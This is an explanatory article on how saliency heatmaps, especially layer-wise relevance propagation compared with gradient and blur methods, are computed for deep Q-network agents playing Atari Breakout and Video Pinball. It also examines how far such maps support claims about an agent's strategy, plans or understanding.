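# What saliency heatmaps reveal about the strategies of deep Q-network agents

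## Deep Q-networks, two Atari games and the step from pixels to strategy

A deep Q-network, or DQN, is a neural network that learns to play a video game from only the screen image and the score. Researchers at the AI company DeepMind introduced it in 2013 on games for the Atari 2600, a home console of the late 1970s, and published an improved version in 2015. A saliency heatmap scores each pixel of the screen by how much it counted towards a network's output. The heatmap is laid over a frame of the game as colour, bright where the method gives a pixel a lot of weight and dark where it gives little.

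From 2016 on, several groups made heatmaps of Atari-playing networks, and some began to read strategies from them. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) describes such readings for two games. In Breakout, an area above the wall of bricks stayed bright, and the researchers took this to mean that the agent was trying to keep the ball there. In Video Pinball, the flippers stayed dark, which was consistent with an agent that steered the ball by shaking the table. In both games, the researchers inferred the agent's strategy from a map of pixels.

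The networks are old, and tiny by present standards. A DQN of the 2015 design, set up for Breakout, has about 1.7 million weights, and *Learning to Play* (2026), a book on reinforcement learning in games, treats the 2013 work as part of the field's history. But going from "the output depended on these inputs" to "the agent is trying to do this" is the same inference in a network of any size, and a small network in a game with one ball and one paddle is a good place to check it.

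### From screen to move

The Atari produces 60 colour pictures a second, each 210 by 160 pixels. In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) turned each picture grey, then shrank and cropped it to 84 by 84 pixels. They used a stack of the last four frames as the network's input, because a single frame does not show which way a ball is moving. Each input has 4 × 84 × 84 = 28,224 brightness values.

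These values pass through a few convolutional layers, which slide small filters across the image and respond to local patterns such as an edge or a moving dot. Fully connected layers then combine the responses and output one number for each action the game allows. Breakout has four actions: left, right, fire (which serves the ball) and do nothing. The network outputs only these four numbers, not a list of intended moves, a picture of the next frame or a label reading "tunnel", so any claim about such things has to be based on something other than the output.

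Each number is a Q-value, the network's estimate of the discounted future score if the agent takes that action now and plays well afterwards. The agent takes the action with the highest Q-value, repeats it for four frames, and then decides again. Sometimes it ignores the Q-values and picks an action at random. During training, this helps it explore, since an agent that always followed its early estimates would seldom find out that they were wrong. Lapuschkin and colleagues started with only random actions, lowered their share step by step to 10 percent, and kept it there for the trained agent.

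Mnih and colleagues plotted the estimated value, a prediction of future score, over 30 frames of Seaquest, a submarine game. The estimate jumped when an enemy appeared at the left of the screen, peaked as the agent's torpedo was about to hit, and fell back to roughly its old level once the enemy had gone. It rose before the agent scored, as a prediction of future score should.

### How later points reach earlier moves

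Nobody tells the network which move was right. It gets only the changes in score, and these may come long after the move that earned them. The quantity it has to estimate is the discounted return, the sum of all future rewards with later ones counting for less:

R = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r₀ is the reward for the present move, r₁ the reward for the next one, and γ (gamma), the discount factor, is a number a little below 1. Adding up a whole game's rewards for every possible course of play would be hopeless. The training rule gets round this with an identity called the Bellman equation, which the best possible Q-values, written Q*, must obey:

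Q*(s, a) = E[ r + γ · max Q*(s′, a′) ]

Here s is the current state (for a DQN, the four frames), a is the action, r is the immediate reward, and s′ is the next state. The maximum is taken over the actions a′ available in s′, and E is the average over any randomness in the game. The value of a move is therefore the points it brings immediately plus the slightly discounted value of the best next move.

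Training uses the identity to set a target. For a recorded step of play, the program computes r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) from the network's current estimates. It then adjusts the weights to move Q(s, a) towards this target, using the squared difference as the error to reduce. The network therefore learns partly from its own estimates, but r, the only term that comes from the game, ties them to actual rewards.

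Suppose that γ is 0.99 and that a ball about to touch a brick will bring one point and nothing more. The network first learns that the frame just before contact is worth about 1. The frame one decision earlier then gets a target of 0 + 0.99 × 1 = 0.99, though no point is scored there, and the frame before that gets 0.98. Twenty decisions back the same point is worth about 0.82, and a hundred back about 0.37. Over many updates, value spreads backwards one step at a time from the brick to the ball's flight and the paddle stroke that sent it there. After enough training, a frame can have a high Q-value long before anything scores, and the pixels that distinguish it from less promising frames will affect the output. Any good predictor of score should therefore produce a bright patch where points are going to come, even if it contains no representation of the route to those points.

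Because neighbouring frames are nearly identical, the program trains on small random batches of past steps instead of following the order of play. It draws these batches from a replay memory that holds up to a million steps. In the version that Lapuschkin and colleagues used, an older, temporarily frozen copy of the network computes the targets, so that they don't shift with every training update. Mnih and colleagues also clipped the rewards in training, so that every gain counted as +1 and every loss as −1, whatever its size. They noted that an agent trained this way cannot tell a large reward from a small one. It therefore learns to favour parts of the screen where it scores often, regardless of how many points each hit is worth.

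The same design and training procedure was used for every game, but each game needed its own network, and a network trained on one game could not play another well, as *Learning to Play* points out. A DQN could be very good at its own game. In Breakout, the 2013 agent averaged 168 points, compared with 31 for an expert human after about two hours' play and 1.2 for random moves. Video Pinball was not among the seven games used in 2013, but the 2015 DQNs played both it and Breakout above human level.

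### The rules of the two games

Breakout has a wall of coloured bricks near the top of the screen, six rows deep on the Atari 2600, and a paddle at the bottom that slides left and right. The player bounces a ball off the paddle into the wall. Each brick the ball hits disappears and adds to the score, with the most valuable bricks at the top. If the ball gets past the paddle, the player loses one of five lives, and the next ball does not appear until the player presses fire. The ball speeds up sharply after it first hits a brick in the third row.

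Breakout players score most easily when the ball is in the gap between the wall and the ceiling. Below the wall, the ball returns to the paddle after each brick, and the player may miss it each time. Above the wall, it bounces between the ceiling and the top row, hitting brick after brick without needing the paddle. To get the ball there, the player clears a column of bricks to make a tunnel through the wall, most conveniently at the side. The Farama Foundation, which maintains the software interface through which agents play Atari games, suggests this strategy in its short description of Breakout. Tunneling is good play by ordinary standards, and many people discover it just as an agent can.

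Video Pinball, from 1980, imitates a pinball table. A plunger launches the ball, and the player scores when it hits bumpers, spinners, targets and rollovers (switches that the ball triggers by passing over them). The player uses two flippers at the bottom centre to knock the ball back up. The player has three balls and earns an extra one by hitting a particular rollover four times, after which a large X appears at the bottom of the screen.

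The player can also move the ball by nudging the table. Holding down the red button and pushing the joystick forces the ball in the chosen direction. Too much nudging causes a tilt, after which the ball in play scores no more points and any extra balls are lost. Atari's description of the game explains these rules and presents nudging as a normal control, alongside the flippers, so nudging is within the rules. A player who could nudge just short of a tilt might hardly need the flippers.

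### Five claims, from used pixels to an understood game

Somebody who looks at a heatmap of Breakout and ends by talking about the agent's intentions has usually made several claims on the way, often in one sentence. Written out separately they are:

1. These pixels counted towards the output.
2. The network uses this object, say the ball or the tunnel.
3. The agent pursues this strategy, say getting the ball above the wall.
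4. The agent holds this plan: it represents the coming moves and acts on them.
5. The agent understands the game.

Each claim needs more evidence than the one before it. Lapuschkin and colleagues made all five in some form about Breakout, although they hedged the last two.

The claim about pixels is the most modest, since it concerns one network, one set of frames and one output number. It still requires the heatmap to be faithful, meaning that the map reflects what the output really depends on. This can't be assumed, because the heatmap depends on the method used to calculate it. Lapuschkin and colleagues used layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which divides the output among the pixels by passing it backwards through the network. Other methods follow different rules and can highlight different pixels.

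A network uses the ball only if its output depends on the ball itself, wherever the ball is, and not on something that tends to accompany it. Bright pixels that coincide with the ball are not enough to show this. In Breakout, several features tend to occur together. By the time there is a tunnel, there are also fewer bricks, and the ball is probably moving fast. Examining many frames helps separate these features, but an intervention, which is a deliberate change to the game, the image or the network, works better. For example, one can fill in the tunnel, leave everything else unchanged, and see whether the Q-values change.

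The third claim is about the agent's behaviour rather than the network's output. In reinforcement learning, "strategy" often means any rule for choosing actions, even a random one, and Mnih and colleagues used it that way. Here it means a regular pattern of behaviour that serves a goal, whatever computation produces it. One tunnel in one game is not enough to show a strategy, because an agent that only returned the ball would also eventually knock a hole in the wall. Evidence of a strategy would be that the agent sends the ball to the same column more often than merely returning it would, does so in game after game, and adjusts when the situation changes.

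Most of this evidence comes from the play itself and could be collected without a heatmap. Lapuschkin and colleagues thought the heatmap was a great shortcut. They wrote that it makes it evident from a single game that the agent "purposely wants to build a tunnel", whereas watching the play alone would take many more games. The shortcut works if the map is faithful and the bright region has only one sensible explanation, though the second condition is easy to overlook.

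An example from Pong, the table-tennis game, shows how much interpretation the step from pixels to strategy can involve. In *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2018) studied a different type of agent, with separate outputs for choosing a move and estimating the score. They made their heatmaps by blurring one small patch of the current frame at a time and measuring how far the output changed. Their Pong agent often won with a shot that its computer opponent could not return. From watching it play, the researchers had supposed that it lured the opponent to the bottom of the screen and then aimed for the top. The heatmap showed that while the agent lined up the shot, its choice of move depended on its own paddle and hardly at all on the ball. They concluded that it was exploiting Pong's determinism by carrying out a fixed series of moves that always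 worked.

That may well be right, and the heatmap did give them reason to doubt the first interpretation. But this agent also had a memory of earlier frames, and the blur changed only the current one. The ball could also appear dark in the heatmap if the agent remembered its course. The claim about pixels holds under either explanation, but the agent's strategy is different. Serving the ball at a new angle, or changing how the opponent moves, would help to decide between them.

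A plan is different from a strategy, but the two are easy to confuse because the same behaviour can come from either. A plan, or look-ahead, is an internal representation of future moves or states that the network uses to choose its present move. Suppose two people drive to work by the same back road. One knows the route and could say which turn comes after next, while the other has simply learned which way feels right at each junction. Both have a strategy, but only the first has a plan, and you could not tell which driver that was from a film of their cars.

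The DQN's training rule gives some reason to think that the agent acts without planning. The rule is model-free, which means that the algorithm never builds a model of how the game responds to moves, and the trained network chooses each move in one pass from pixels to Q-values, without trying out any continuation. Something like a forecast could still have formed in the middle layers. But a long, well-aimed sequence of moves is weak evidence of a plan, since this kind of training can produce such sequences without one. Lapuschkin and colleagues considered both interpretations. They wrote that building a tunnel can count as an advanced task for which the system "has to plan ahead many steps in advance", or that the only intelligence may lie in the design of the training, which rewards delayed gratification. A heatmap of the tunnel looks the same in either case. To choose between the interpretations,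 one would have to find a representation of the future inside the network and show that changing it changes the move.

Understanding is the hardest of the five to define. A workable definition is a grasp of the game's rules and aims that carries over to situations the agent has rarely or never met. Testing for it means observing the agent in such situations, so a heatmap from ordinary play is not enough. Lapuschkin and colleagues credited their Breakout agent with an appropriate "understanding" (their quotation marks). One paragraph later, they described it failing to put a new ball into play on a nearly empty board, which required only one press of the fire button.

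## How a Q-value is traced back to pixels

Heatmap methods define a pixel's contribution to a DQN's output in different ways. LRP gives each pixel a share of the Q-value, while other methods measure how much the Q-value would change if the pixel changed. The two approaches can give completely different results for the same pixel in the same network, even when both are applied correctly.

### Dividing the output, one layer at a time

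LRP starts from the network's output Q-values, and Lapuschkin and colleagues used only the largest, which belongs to the agent's preferred action. If that value is 7, LRP distributes 7 units of relevance back to the last hidden layer, which has 512 neurons in the 2015 design, then through the three convolutional layers, and finally to the pixels of the four input frames. The result explains the size of one Q-value but not why the agent prefers that action, which depends on the difference between two Q-values.

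The method comes from Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, who built it around a conservation law. The relevance in every layer should add up to the same total, the output itself, so that for the pixels

Σ R_p = f(x)

where R_p is the relevance of pixel p and f(x) is the network's output for the input x. Bach and colleagues stressed that this is a constraint and not yet an algorithm, because many divisions satisfy it. Giving every pixel an equal share of the 7 would conserve relevance perfectly and explain nothing. The rule for choosing the shares therefore does most of the work.

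The simplest rule follows the network's own arithmetic. A neuron i with activity x_i, connected to a neuron j by the weight w_ij, contributes z_ij = x_i · w_ij. Neuron j adds up its contributions and a constant called the bias, then applies a ReLU, which replaces any negative result with zero. On the way back, neuron j passes its relevance to its inputs in proportion to what they contributed:

R_i←j = (z_ij / Σ z_ij) · R_j

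The sum runs over all the inputs to j. An input that supplied two thirds of the total receives two thirds of j's relevance. Each neuron then adds up the relevance it received from all the neurons it fed into, and the procedure repeats one layer further down.

This works well until contributions of opposite sign nearly cancel. With contributions of 101 and −100, the total is 1, and the two inputs get 101 times and −100 times the relevance they are supposed to share. The alpha-beta rule avoids this by handling positive and negative contributions separately:

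R_i←j = (α · z_ij⁺ / Σ z_ij⁺ + β · z_ij⁻ / Σ z_ij⁻) · R_j,  with α + β = 1

The superscripts mark the positive and negative parts. Some papers put a minus sign before β and require α − β = 1 instead. *Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (2016) uses that convention and recommends α = 2 and β = 1 because they produce "nice-looking and sharp heatmaps". Lapuschkin and colleagues used the equivalent setting for an image classifier. For the Atari agents they chose α = 1 and β = 0, which mean the same in both conventions.

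When β is zero, the second half of the formula disappears, so each neuron passes all its relevance to the inputs that excited it and none to those that inhibited it. This choice also has a theoretical justification. In a network of ReLU neurons, it follows from a "deep Taylor decomposition", which approximates each neuron's relevance with a linear expansion around a nearby point where that relevance is zero.

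The formula alone implies that such a map cannot show evidence against a positive Q-value. Suppose that some neurons in the last hidden layer add 10 to the estimate and others subtract 3. The first group receives all 7 units of relevance and the second receives none, so no pixel can receive negative relevance. If a ball that is about to slip past the paddle only lowers the estimate, its pixels stay dark, as they would if they had no effect on the estimate. Breakout's score never falls, so a sensible estimate there is positive, and practically every bright region will have "positive relevance", whatever it depicts.

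Biases cause a less visible distortion. A bias adds the same amount whatever is on the screen. Bach and colleagues noted that it absorbs some of the relevance, so the pixels' total falls short of the output. But the denominator in Lapuschkin and colleagues' formula contains only the inputs' contributions, so the inputs also receive the bias's share. If a neuron has one input that contributes 1 and a bias of 2, its activity is 3, and the input receives the relevance of all 3. Part of what the map shows may therefore be expected score that the network would have predicted from almost any screen, spread over what is on this one.

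### A worked example with two pixels

A network small enough to calculate by hand shows how far the possible meanings of "counted" can come apart. It has two pixels, a₁ and a₂, both with brightness 1, and two hidden neurons:

h₁ = ReLU(2a₁ + a₂) = 3

h₂ = ReLU(−a₁ + 3a₂) = 2

Q = h₁ + 2h₂ = 7

LRP, with α = 1 and β = 0 throughout, starts with the 7 at the output. h₁ contributed 3 of this and h₂ contributed 2 × 2 = 4, so these are their relevances. Two thirds of h₁'s input came from a₁, so a₁ gets 2 and a₂ gets 1. In h₂, a₁ contributed −1 and a₂ contributed 3. Only the positive contribution counts, so a₂ gets all 4. The totals are 2 for a₁ and 5 for a₂, which add up to 7 as they should.

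If a₁ is set to 0, h₁ falls from 3 to 1 and h₂ rises from 2 to 3, so Q is still 1 + 2 × 3 = 7. The first pixel has relevance 2, yet removing it doesn't change the output. The gradient, which is the rate at which Q changes when a₁ changes slightly, is also zero: 1 × 2 + 2 × (−1) = 0.

| Measure | a₁ | a₂ |
|---|---|---|
| LRP, α = 1 and β = 0 | 2 | 5 |
| LRP, simple proportional rule | 0 | 7 |
| Fall in Q when the pixel is set to 0 | 0 | 5 |
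| Gradient of Q | 0 | 7 |

All these numbers are correct. The relevance of 2 means that a₁ supplied two thirds of the excitation of a neuron that accounted for 3 of the 7 points. Switching a₁ off gives zero because Q would be the same if that pixel were black. The gradient is also zero, but it measures only the effect of a slight change in brightness. It matches the effect of switching the pixel off here because neither neuron reaches the flat part of its ReLU as a₁ darkens to black. Extrapolating from a₂'s gradient of 7 gives a fall of 7 in Q if that pixel goes black, but Q falls by only 5 because h₂ stops at zero instead of going negative.

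The simple proportional rule gives a₁ no relevance because it also counts the negative contribution. The pixel gets 2 through h₁ and −2 through h₂, where it lowered the activation of a neuron that raised the estimate. The 2 in the first row therefore comes from setting β to zero, and a heatmap made with the proportional rule would show a₁ as dark. In a network of ReLUs without biases, the proportional rule always gives the same result as multiplying each input by its gradient.

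Something similar could happen in Breakout. A standing brick is a point to be won, but it may also block the ball's way to the space above the wall. If these two effects on the estimate cancelled, removing the brick would leave Q unchanged, but LRP with these settings could still highlight it. The network would have used the brick in the sense that its hidden neurons responded to it, but it would be wrong to infer from the bright patch that the agent would expect a different score without the brick.

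### Why empty black pixels can light up

The alpha-beta rule has an awkward consequence where the network meets the screen. A pixel contributes its brightness times a weight, and black has brightness 0. A black pixel would therefore never get any relevance, and most of a Breakout screen is black. Lapuschkin and colleagues wanted to be able to distribute relevance to every pixel, so in the lowest layer they switched to the w-squared rule:

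R_i←j = (w_ij² / Σ w_ij²) · R_j

This formula does not include brightness, so once training has fixed the weights, a first-layer neuron always spreads its relevance over its patch of screen in the same pattern. The image on the screen still determines how active the neuron is, and so how much relevance it has to spread.

The squares have a geometric meaning. The smallest overall change to a patch that would bring an active first-layer neuron down to zero alters each pixel in proportion to its weight. The effect of altering a pixel by a given amount is also proportional to its weight, so each pixel's share of the fall is its squared weight divided by the sum of the squared weights.

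Squaring the weights removes their sign, so a black pixel receives relevance whether its weight is negative or positive. This makes sense for a negative weight, because brightening the pixel would weaken the neuron, so the neuron's activity depends on that spot being empty. For a positive weight, the calculation requires making the pixel darker than black, which is impossible.

In the small network with a₁ switched off, the hidden neurons h₁ and h₂ have relevance 1 and 6. If the alpha-beta rule were also used at the input layer, a₁ would get 0 and a₂ would get all 7. The w-squared rule instead gives a₁ four fifths of h₁'s relevance and one tenth of h₂'s, for a total of 1.4, and gives a₂ the remaining 5.6. A black pixel therefore gets a fifth of the total relevance, even though fully lighting it would not change the network's output.

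These formulas imply that an empty area can light up in two ways in a real DQN's heatmap. Close to an object, a first-layer neuron may cover both the object and some of the black around it, and it spreads its relevance over both. Further away, where the patch is completely black, the weighted inputs are all zero, but a neuron with a positive bias is still active. If later layers use its activity to raise the Q-value, it receives relevance and passes it on to black pixels. This could reflect a real dependence on the area being empty or just a constant baseline, and the heatmap looks the same in either case. The ambiguity affects heatmaps of Breakout, where the area above the bricks is mostly empty.

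### How wide a patch each neuron covers

The network's architecture also adds some blur. In the 2015 design, each first-layer filter covers 8 by 8 pixels, and neighbouring positions are 4 pixels apart. The second layer combines blocks of 4 by 4 first-layer positions, so its patches are 8 + 3 × 4 = 20 pixels wide. These patches are 8 pixels apart. The third layer combines blocks of 3 by 3 of them, so its own patches are 20 + 2 × 8 = 36 pixels wide.

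The input is only 84 pixels wide, so each neuron in the last convolutional layer draws on a patch covering 43 percent of the screen's width and height. At the original Atari resolution, this patch is about 69 pixels wide and 90 high, which is taller than the gap between the bricks and the ceiling. The fully connected layers receive input only from these neurons.

Relevance can concentrate around a small object instead of filling such a patch, because the hidden layers pass it only to neurons that were active and helped to excite the one above. But the last step always spreads it over areas of 8 by 8 pixels, which are larger than the ball, so the heatmap should show some halo around the ball even if the network's output depends only on the ball. A diffuse region is also weak evidence that the network represents a region at all, since it might be several overlapping patches around a few features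 that matter.

### From relevance values to a coloured picture

The backward pass produces four layers of relevance, one for each input frame. Lapuschkin and colleagues added them together pixel by pixel, which preserves the total relevance but loses the order of the frames. A moving ball occupies a slightly different place in each frame, so its relevance can form a short trail. Someone who sees the map over a single frame may mistake the ball's earlier positions for places it is heading. The sum also hides whether the network relied on the ball's latest position or on the change from one frame to the next.

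Next, they divided every value by the largest absolute value in the frame:

R_i ← R_i / max |R_j|

Dividing each frame's relevance values by the largest absolute value sets the brightest pixel to 1 or −1, so colours can be compared only within a frame. If the brightest pixel, on the ball, has relevance 0.40 and a pixel above the bricks has 0.04, the second pixel is displayed at a tenth of full brightness. If the ball's peak drops to 0.05 in a later frame and the other pixel stays at 0.04, that pixel is displayed at four fifths of full brightness, eight times brighter than before. When a region brightens in a heatmap video, viewers therefore need the undivided values to tell whether its relevance rose or the frame's peak fell.

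Finally, they enlarged the map to the original 210 by 160 pixels using linear interpolation, which fills the gaps with intermediate values. This turns 7,056 calculated values into 33,600 displayed ones, so the displayed map is smoother than the calculated one.

To show the course of a game, they added up the relevance along each row of the screen and plotted these totals against time, then applied a gamma correction of 0.5 to make the plots easier to read. If this is the usual operation of raising each value to the power 0.5, a point at 4 percent of full strength appears at 20 percent, while the strongest points stay the same. This is a reasonable way to make a faint picture visible, provided readers don't judge quantities from it by eye.

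### Measuring change instead of shares

Sensitivity analysis is older and simpler than LRP. It uses the gradient of the output with respect to each input value, which the program can calculate in one backward pass. A DQN has four values for every pixel position, so Lapuschkin and colleagues combined the four gradients into one number:

S_p = √( Σ (∂Q/∂x_t,p)² )

Here x_t,p is the brightness of pixel p in frame t, and the sum runs over the four frames. A high value means a slight change in brightness at p would alter the Q-value a lot. Because the terms are squared, the sum doesn't show whether the Q-value would go up or down.

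According to Lapuschkin and colleagues, LRP explains a function's output, while sensitivity analysis explains its local variation. Bach and colleagues had already argued that a function's output and its local variation have no direct relationship. Adding 100 to every Q-value, for instance, would leave every gradient unchanged. The gradient is therefore a poor guide to why the expected score is 7 and not 0, but it is a natural measure of which small changes would matter.

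Gradient maps also tend to be noisy. A variant called SmoothGrad averages the gradients from many copies of the input, each with random noise added. Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used 20 noisy copies of each input.

Greydanus and colleagues had a more basic objection to gradients. The slight change that most affects a network's output may be one that never occurs in the game, such as a faint speckle over the whole screen. They wanted to change the picture in a way that meant something, and to remove information without adding any. Covering part of the picture with a grey square, an earlier method, adds a shape with edges that the network may respond to. Their blur avoids this:

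Φ(I, i, j) = I ⊙ (1 − M) + A ⊙ M

I is the current frame, A is a blurred copy of it, and ⊙ means multiplying pixel by pixel. M is a soft circular mask centred on the point (i, j), with a standard deviation of 5 pixels. The new frame is mostly the blurred copy near the centre and mostly the original further out. If the ball is at (i, j), the blur spreads out its pixels and makes its position less certain.

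They then ran the network on both versions and scored the point by the difference:

S(i, j) = ½ ‖π(I) − π(I′)‖²

I′ is the input I with the blur applied to its latest frame, and π stands for the numbers from which the agent calculates its move probabilities. These numbers gave sharper maps than the probabilities themselves. The corresponding formula for V, the agent's estimate of future score, is ½ (V(I) − V(I′))². Replacing V with a Q-value would give the corresponding map for a DQN.

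The calculation is slow because each point needs its own run of the network. Greydanus and colleagues tested only every fifth pixel in each direction and filled in the rest, which takes 256 runs per map for their 80 by 80 pixel frames. LRP needs one forward and one backward run.

Because this method changes the picture and observes the result, it comes closer to an intervention than LRP does. But blurring a completely black area away from any object leaves it black, so the score there is exactly zero even if the network relies heavily on the area being empty. LRP with the w-squared rule can make the opposite error, highlighting an empty area that makes no difference to the output. Blurring scores also exaggerate contrasts because they square the change in output, so a spot where blurring changes the output by 2 scores a hundred times as much as a spot where it changes it by 0.2.

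### The ball and the tunnel under LRP and gradients

Lapuschkin and colleagues trained six Breakout networks and applied both LRP and sensitivity analysis to each. They measured how much relevance each method assigned to the ball, the paddle and the tunnel over a sequence of 500 game states.

The LRP maps followed the objects closely. The gradient maps were more spread out and followed the general area of the ball, with more saliency around the ball than on it. When the researchers plotted the maps over time, both methods showed the ball moving up and down the screen, but its path was much more blurred with gradients. The methods differed most clearly on the tunnel. Its share of the relevance in the LRP maps grew as training went on, while the gradient maps did not respond to it in any of the six networks.

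Their explanation for the strong response next to the ball is that a gradient shows where a change would matter, so the response marks where the ball would have to move to change the Q-values most steeply. This is plausible, since a little extra brightness beside the ball resembles a ball in a slightly different position. The response is also useful for judging how closely the network depends on the ball's exact location. Moving the ball by a pixel or two and recording the Q-values would test the explanation directly.

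As for the tunnel, they concluded that gradients cannot indicate parts of the game that are important in themselves, and that LRP's maps are clearer. They were not entirely neutral, since Binder, Montavon, Müller and Samek had helped invent LRP. But others have also found its maps clearer. Beylier and colleagues used the same LRP rules on agents that play a custom version of Pong, and compared the maps with those from gradients, SmoothGrad and blurring. They measured how much of each map fell on game objects and how much on the background, averaging over 50 agents for each version of the game. LRP put the largest share on the objects, while the other three methods each put more than 60 percent on the background. The researchers took this as support for using LRP as their main method, but they also checked their key results with the other three.

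A map that marks only the objects is easier to read but not necessarily more faithful. The blurring method puts saliency on the background by construction. Its mask still has about 60 percent of its central strength 5 pixels from the centre, so blurring an empty spot near the ball also blurs the ball, and the map attributes the effect to the empty spot. But saliency on the background can also be correct. If the output depends on where the ball might have been, or on a space being clear, a faithful map has to mark some background. Beylier and colleagues acknowledge that there is no known correct map to compare any of these with.

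The disagreement about the tunnel is harder to settle. A gradient near zero means that a faint speck of light in the tunnel would hardly affect the Q-value. Filling the tunnel with bricks is a much bigger change, and the network might respond strongly. So we can't tell from the blank gradient map whether the network depends on the tunnel.

The choice of input rule weakens the LRP result. Lapuschkin and colleagues defined the tunnel as the cleared pixels in the leftmost and rightmost columns of the wall. These pixels are black, so they would have received exactly zero relevance under the alpha-beta rule. All the relevance that LRP found in the tunnel is therefore due to the w-squared rule. A first-layer filter is also wider than a tunnel one brick across, so some of this relevance may belong to the bricks next to the gap.

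The input rule can't fully explain the rise in the tunnel's share, because the researchers compared networks from different stages of training on the same game states and with the same rules. The rise must come from changes in the network's weights. As the agents improved, something about that part of the screen came to matter more to the LRP calculation, possibly the gap itself, the edges of the bricks around it, or how few bricks were left in the column.

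## Breakout: the ball, the tunnel and the cloud above the bricks

The figures for the tunnel's share of relevance are averages over hundreds of game states. The claim that the agent was trying to keep the ball above the wall comes from a less formal analysis, in which Lapuschkin and colleagues followed a trained network through Breakout and described its heatmaps at each stage of play.

### From the first ball to the open tunnel

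Early in the game, nearly all the relevance is on the ball. The agent follows it with the paddle, but the paddle stays dark in the heatmap most of the time and lights up strongly only for a brief moment, just before the falling ball reaches it. This makes sense for an estimate of future score. While the ball is far away, the agent can still get under it from most positions, so the paddle's position matters little. Just before contact, it decides whether the ball stays in play.

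The heatmap also shows a weak, even glow around the coloured bricks. Lapuschkin and colleagues described this as the area where the model aims to shoot the ball, but the heatmap doesn't establish that the model is aiming. Every brick is worth points, so a good estimate of future score should depend on the bricks whether or not the agent can direct the ball at them. Because the glow is even, it also gives no sign that the agent prefers one column to another.

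The heatmaps change when the ball hits an exposed brick in the third row from the bottom and doubles its speed. According to Lapuschkin and colleagues, the agent detects the higher speed and begins the second phase of its strategy, which is to send the ball towards the leftmost column and open a tunnel there. The heatmaps now show relevance on both the ball and that column.

A DQN can't have phases the way a person does, though, because it carries nothing from one decision to the next except what is visible in the four input frames. It cannot store a plan to dig a tunnel, so if its behaviour changes, the screen must have changed. Here the ball speeds up and the wall becomes dented at about the same time, because the ball has to get past the two lowest rows before it can hit the third and speed up. The network could be responding to either change. Speeding up the ball in front of an intact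 wall would help to show which.

Once the tunnel is open, the ball passes through it and bounces around above the bricks. The heatmaps now show a diffuse bright region there, the relevance cloud, which remains even when the ball has come back below the wall. Lapuschkin and colleagues wrote that the cloud "clearly reveals the agent's strategy".

The evidence for the cloud is what the researchers saw in the heatmaps. They measured relevance only on the ball, the paddle and the tunnel, so they gave no figure for the cloud. The *Description of Supplementary Files* for their heatmap video lists the same three things as relevant to the agent's decision and doesn't mention the area above the wall.

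### Why the cloud looks like a goal

Even so, the argument from the cloud is a good one. Most bright patches in a Breakout heatmap are on an object, such as the ball or the paddle, and object tracking can explain them without any mention of goals. But when the ball is below the wall, the space above is empty, so tracking the ball doesn't explain why that space is bright. The cloud can't be left over from an earlier visit by the ball either, because the four input frames cover only a fraction of a second, and after that the only trace of the visit is the bricks the ball destroyed.

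The cloud's timing and location are also consistent with a link to the agent's strategy. The cloud becomes prominent when the ball can get above the wall, and it covers the area where the ball scores quickly with little risk of being lost. The agent keeps getting the ball to that area, and the value of its preferred action seems to depend on the area even when the ball is elsewhere, so it is reasonable to suspect that this behavior and this dependence are connected.

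Zahavy, Baram and Mannor (2016), in *Graying the black box*, had already found similar stages in the activity of a DQN's neurons. They recorded the 512 neurons in its last hidden layer over 120,000 game states, then mapped the states so that those with similar activity were close together. States in which the agent was opening a tunnel on the left formed one group of clusters, and states after the tunnel was open formed another. Within the second group, the clusters differed by whether the ball was above or below the bricks. The researchers described the agent's policy as carving a tunnel on the left and then keeping the ball above the bricks for as long as possible.

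They also noted that once the agent entered the tunnel-digging clusters, it did not leave them until the tunnel was finished. The game itself explains some of this, because bricks don't come back until the player clears the screen, so any agent's game goes from a full wall to a broken one. But the clusters suggest that the network distinguishes the situations that matter for the tunnel strategy.

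Other researchers have made the same inference from gradients. *Are Gradient-based Saliency Maps Useful in Deep Reinforcement Learning?* (2020) includes a Breakout frame with a red oval around part of the map. According to the caption, the agent "started to understand" which region would bring higher future rewards and where it had to shoot. Gradient methods do not use the w-squared rule, so this kind of response can appear without it. However, this was one frame from a later DQN variant, and the gradient maps of Lapuschkin and colleagues did not respond to the tunnel.

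### Other ways to get the same cloud

The most obvious alternative is that the cloud reflects a high expected score. The Q-value should be high whenever there is a tunnel, because a lot of points are likely to follow. Zahavy and colleagues observed this in their DQN, whose estimate rose gradually as the bricks in the tunnel disappeared and was highest once the tunnel was open. LRP has to assign this extra value to some part of the screen. The cloud might then mean only that many points are coming, which could be true even if the agent just returned the ball and it entered the tunnel by chance.

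This doesn't fully explain why the bright region is above the wall, since the tunnel alone would be enough to predict the points. The pattern of missing bricks might explain it. Once the ball is above the wall, it removes bricks from the top rows and leaves a ragged edge. The w-squared rule would spread relevance from this edge onto the black pixels beside it, which could produce a diffuse band above the bricks. The band would remain when the ball dropped below the wall, because the bricks would still be missing.

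These two explanations overlap, because the network can only estimate the score from what is on the screen. It might even use the score display, since Zahavy and colleagues found that their gradient maps marked the digits there. It is unclear whether the network responds to an open route or just to the look of a damaged wall. A bug in Zahavy and colleagues' emulator sometimes let the ball through a tunnel that still had bricks in it. The network put these states in a separate cluster and gave them high values like those of other tunnel states. The researchers concluded that it had learned something about the game's dynamics and not only about pixels. But a ball that has passed through an unfinished tunnel is visible on the screen, so the network may have needed only the pixels.

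It is also possible that the network responds to that part of the screen regardless of what is there. It applies the same convolutional filters across the whole screen, but its first fully connected layer has separate weights for each position. If most of the high-value frames in training had activity near the top left, the network could learn to give that area extra weight. Neurons with a positive bias could then pass relevance to the empty space.

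The cloud could be a fixed response, present from the start, even though Lapuschkin and colleagues describe it only after the tunnel is open. Because they scale the values within each frame, a constant faint response would look stronger whenever the peak, usually on the ball, became weaker. The weak glow around the bricks early in the game could be part of the same response.

The easiest way to check this without changing the game is to add up the unscaled relevance above the wall in every frame, starting with the first serve, and plot it next to the Q-value. A fixed response to the location would give a roughly level line. If the relevance jumped when the tunnel opened, a fixed response could not be the whole explanation, but either expected score or the brick pattern could still explain the jump.

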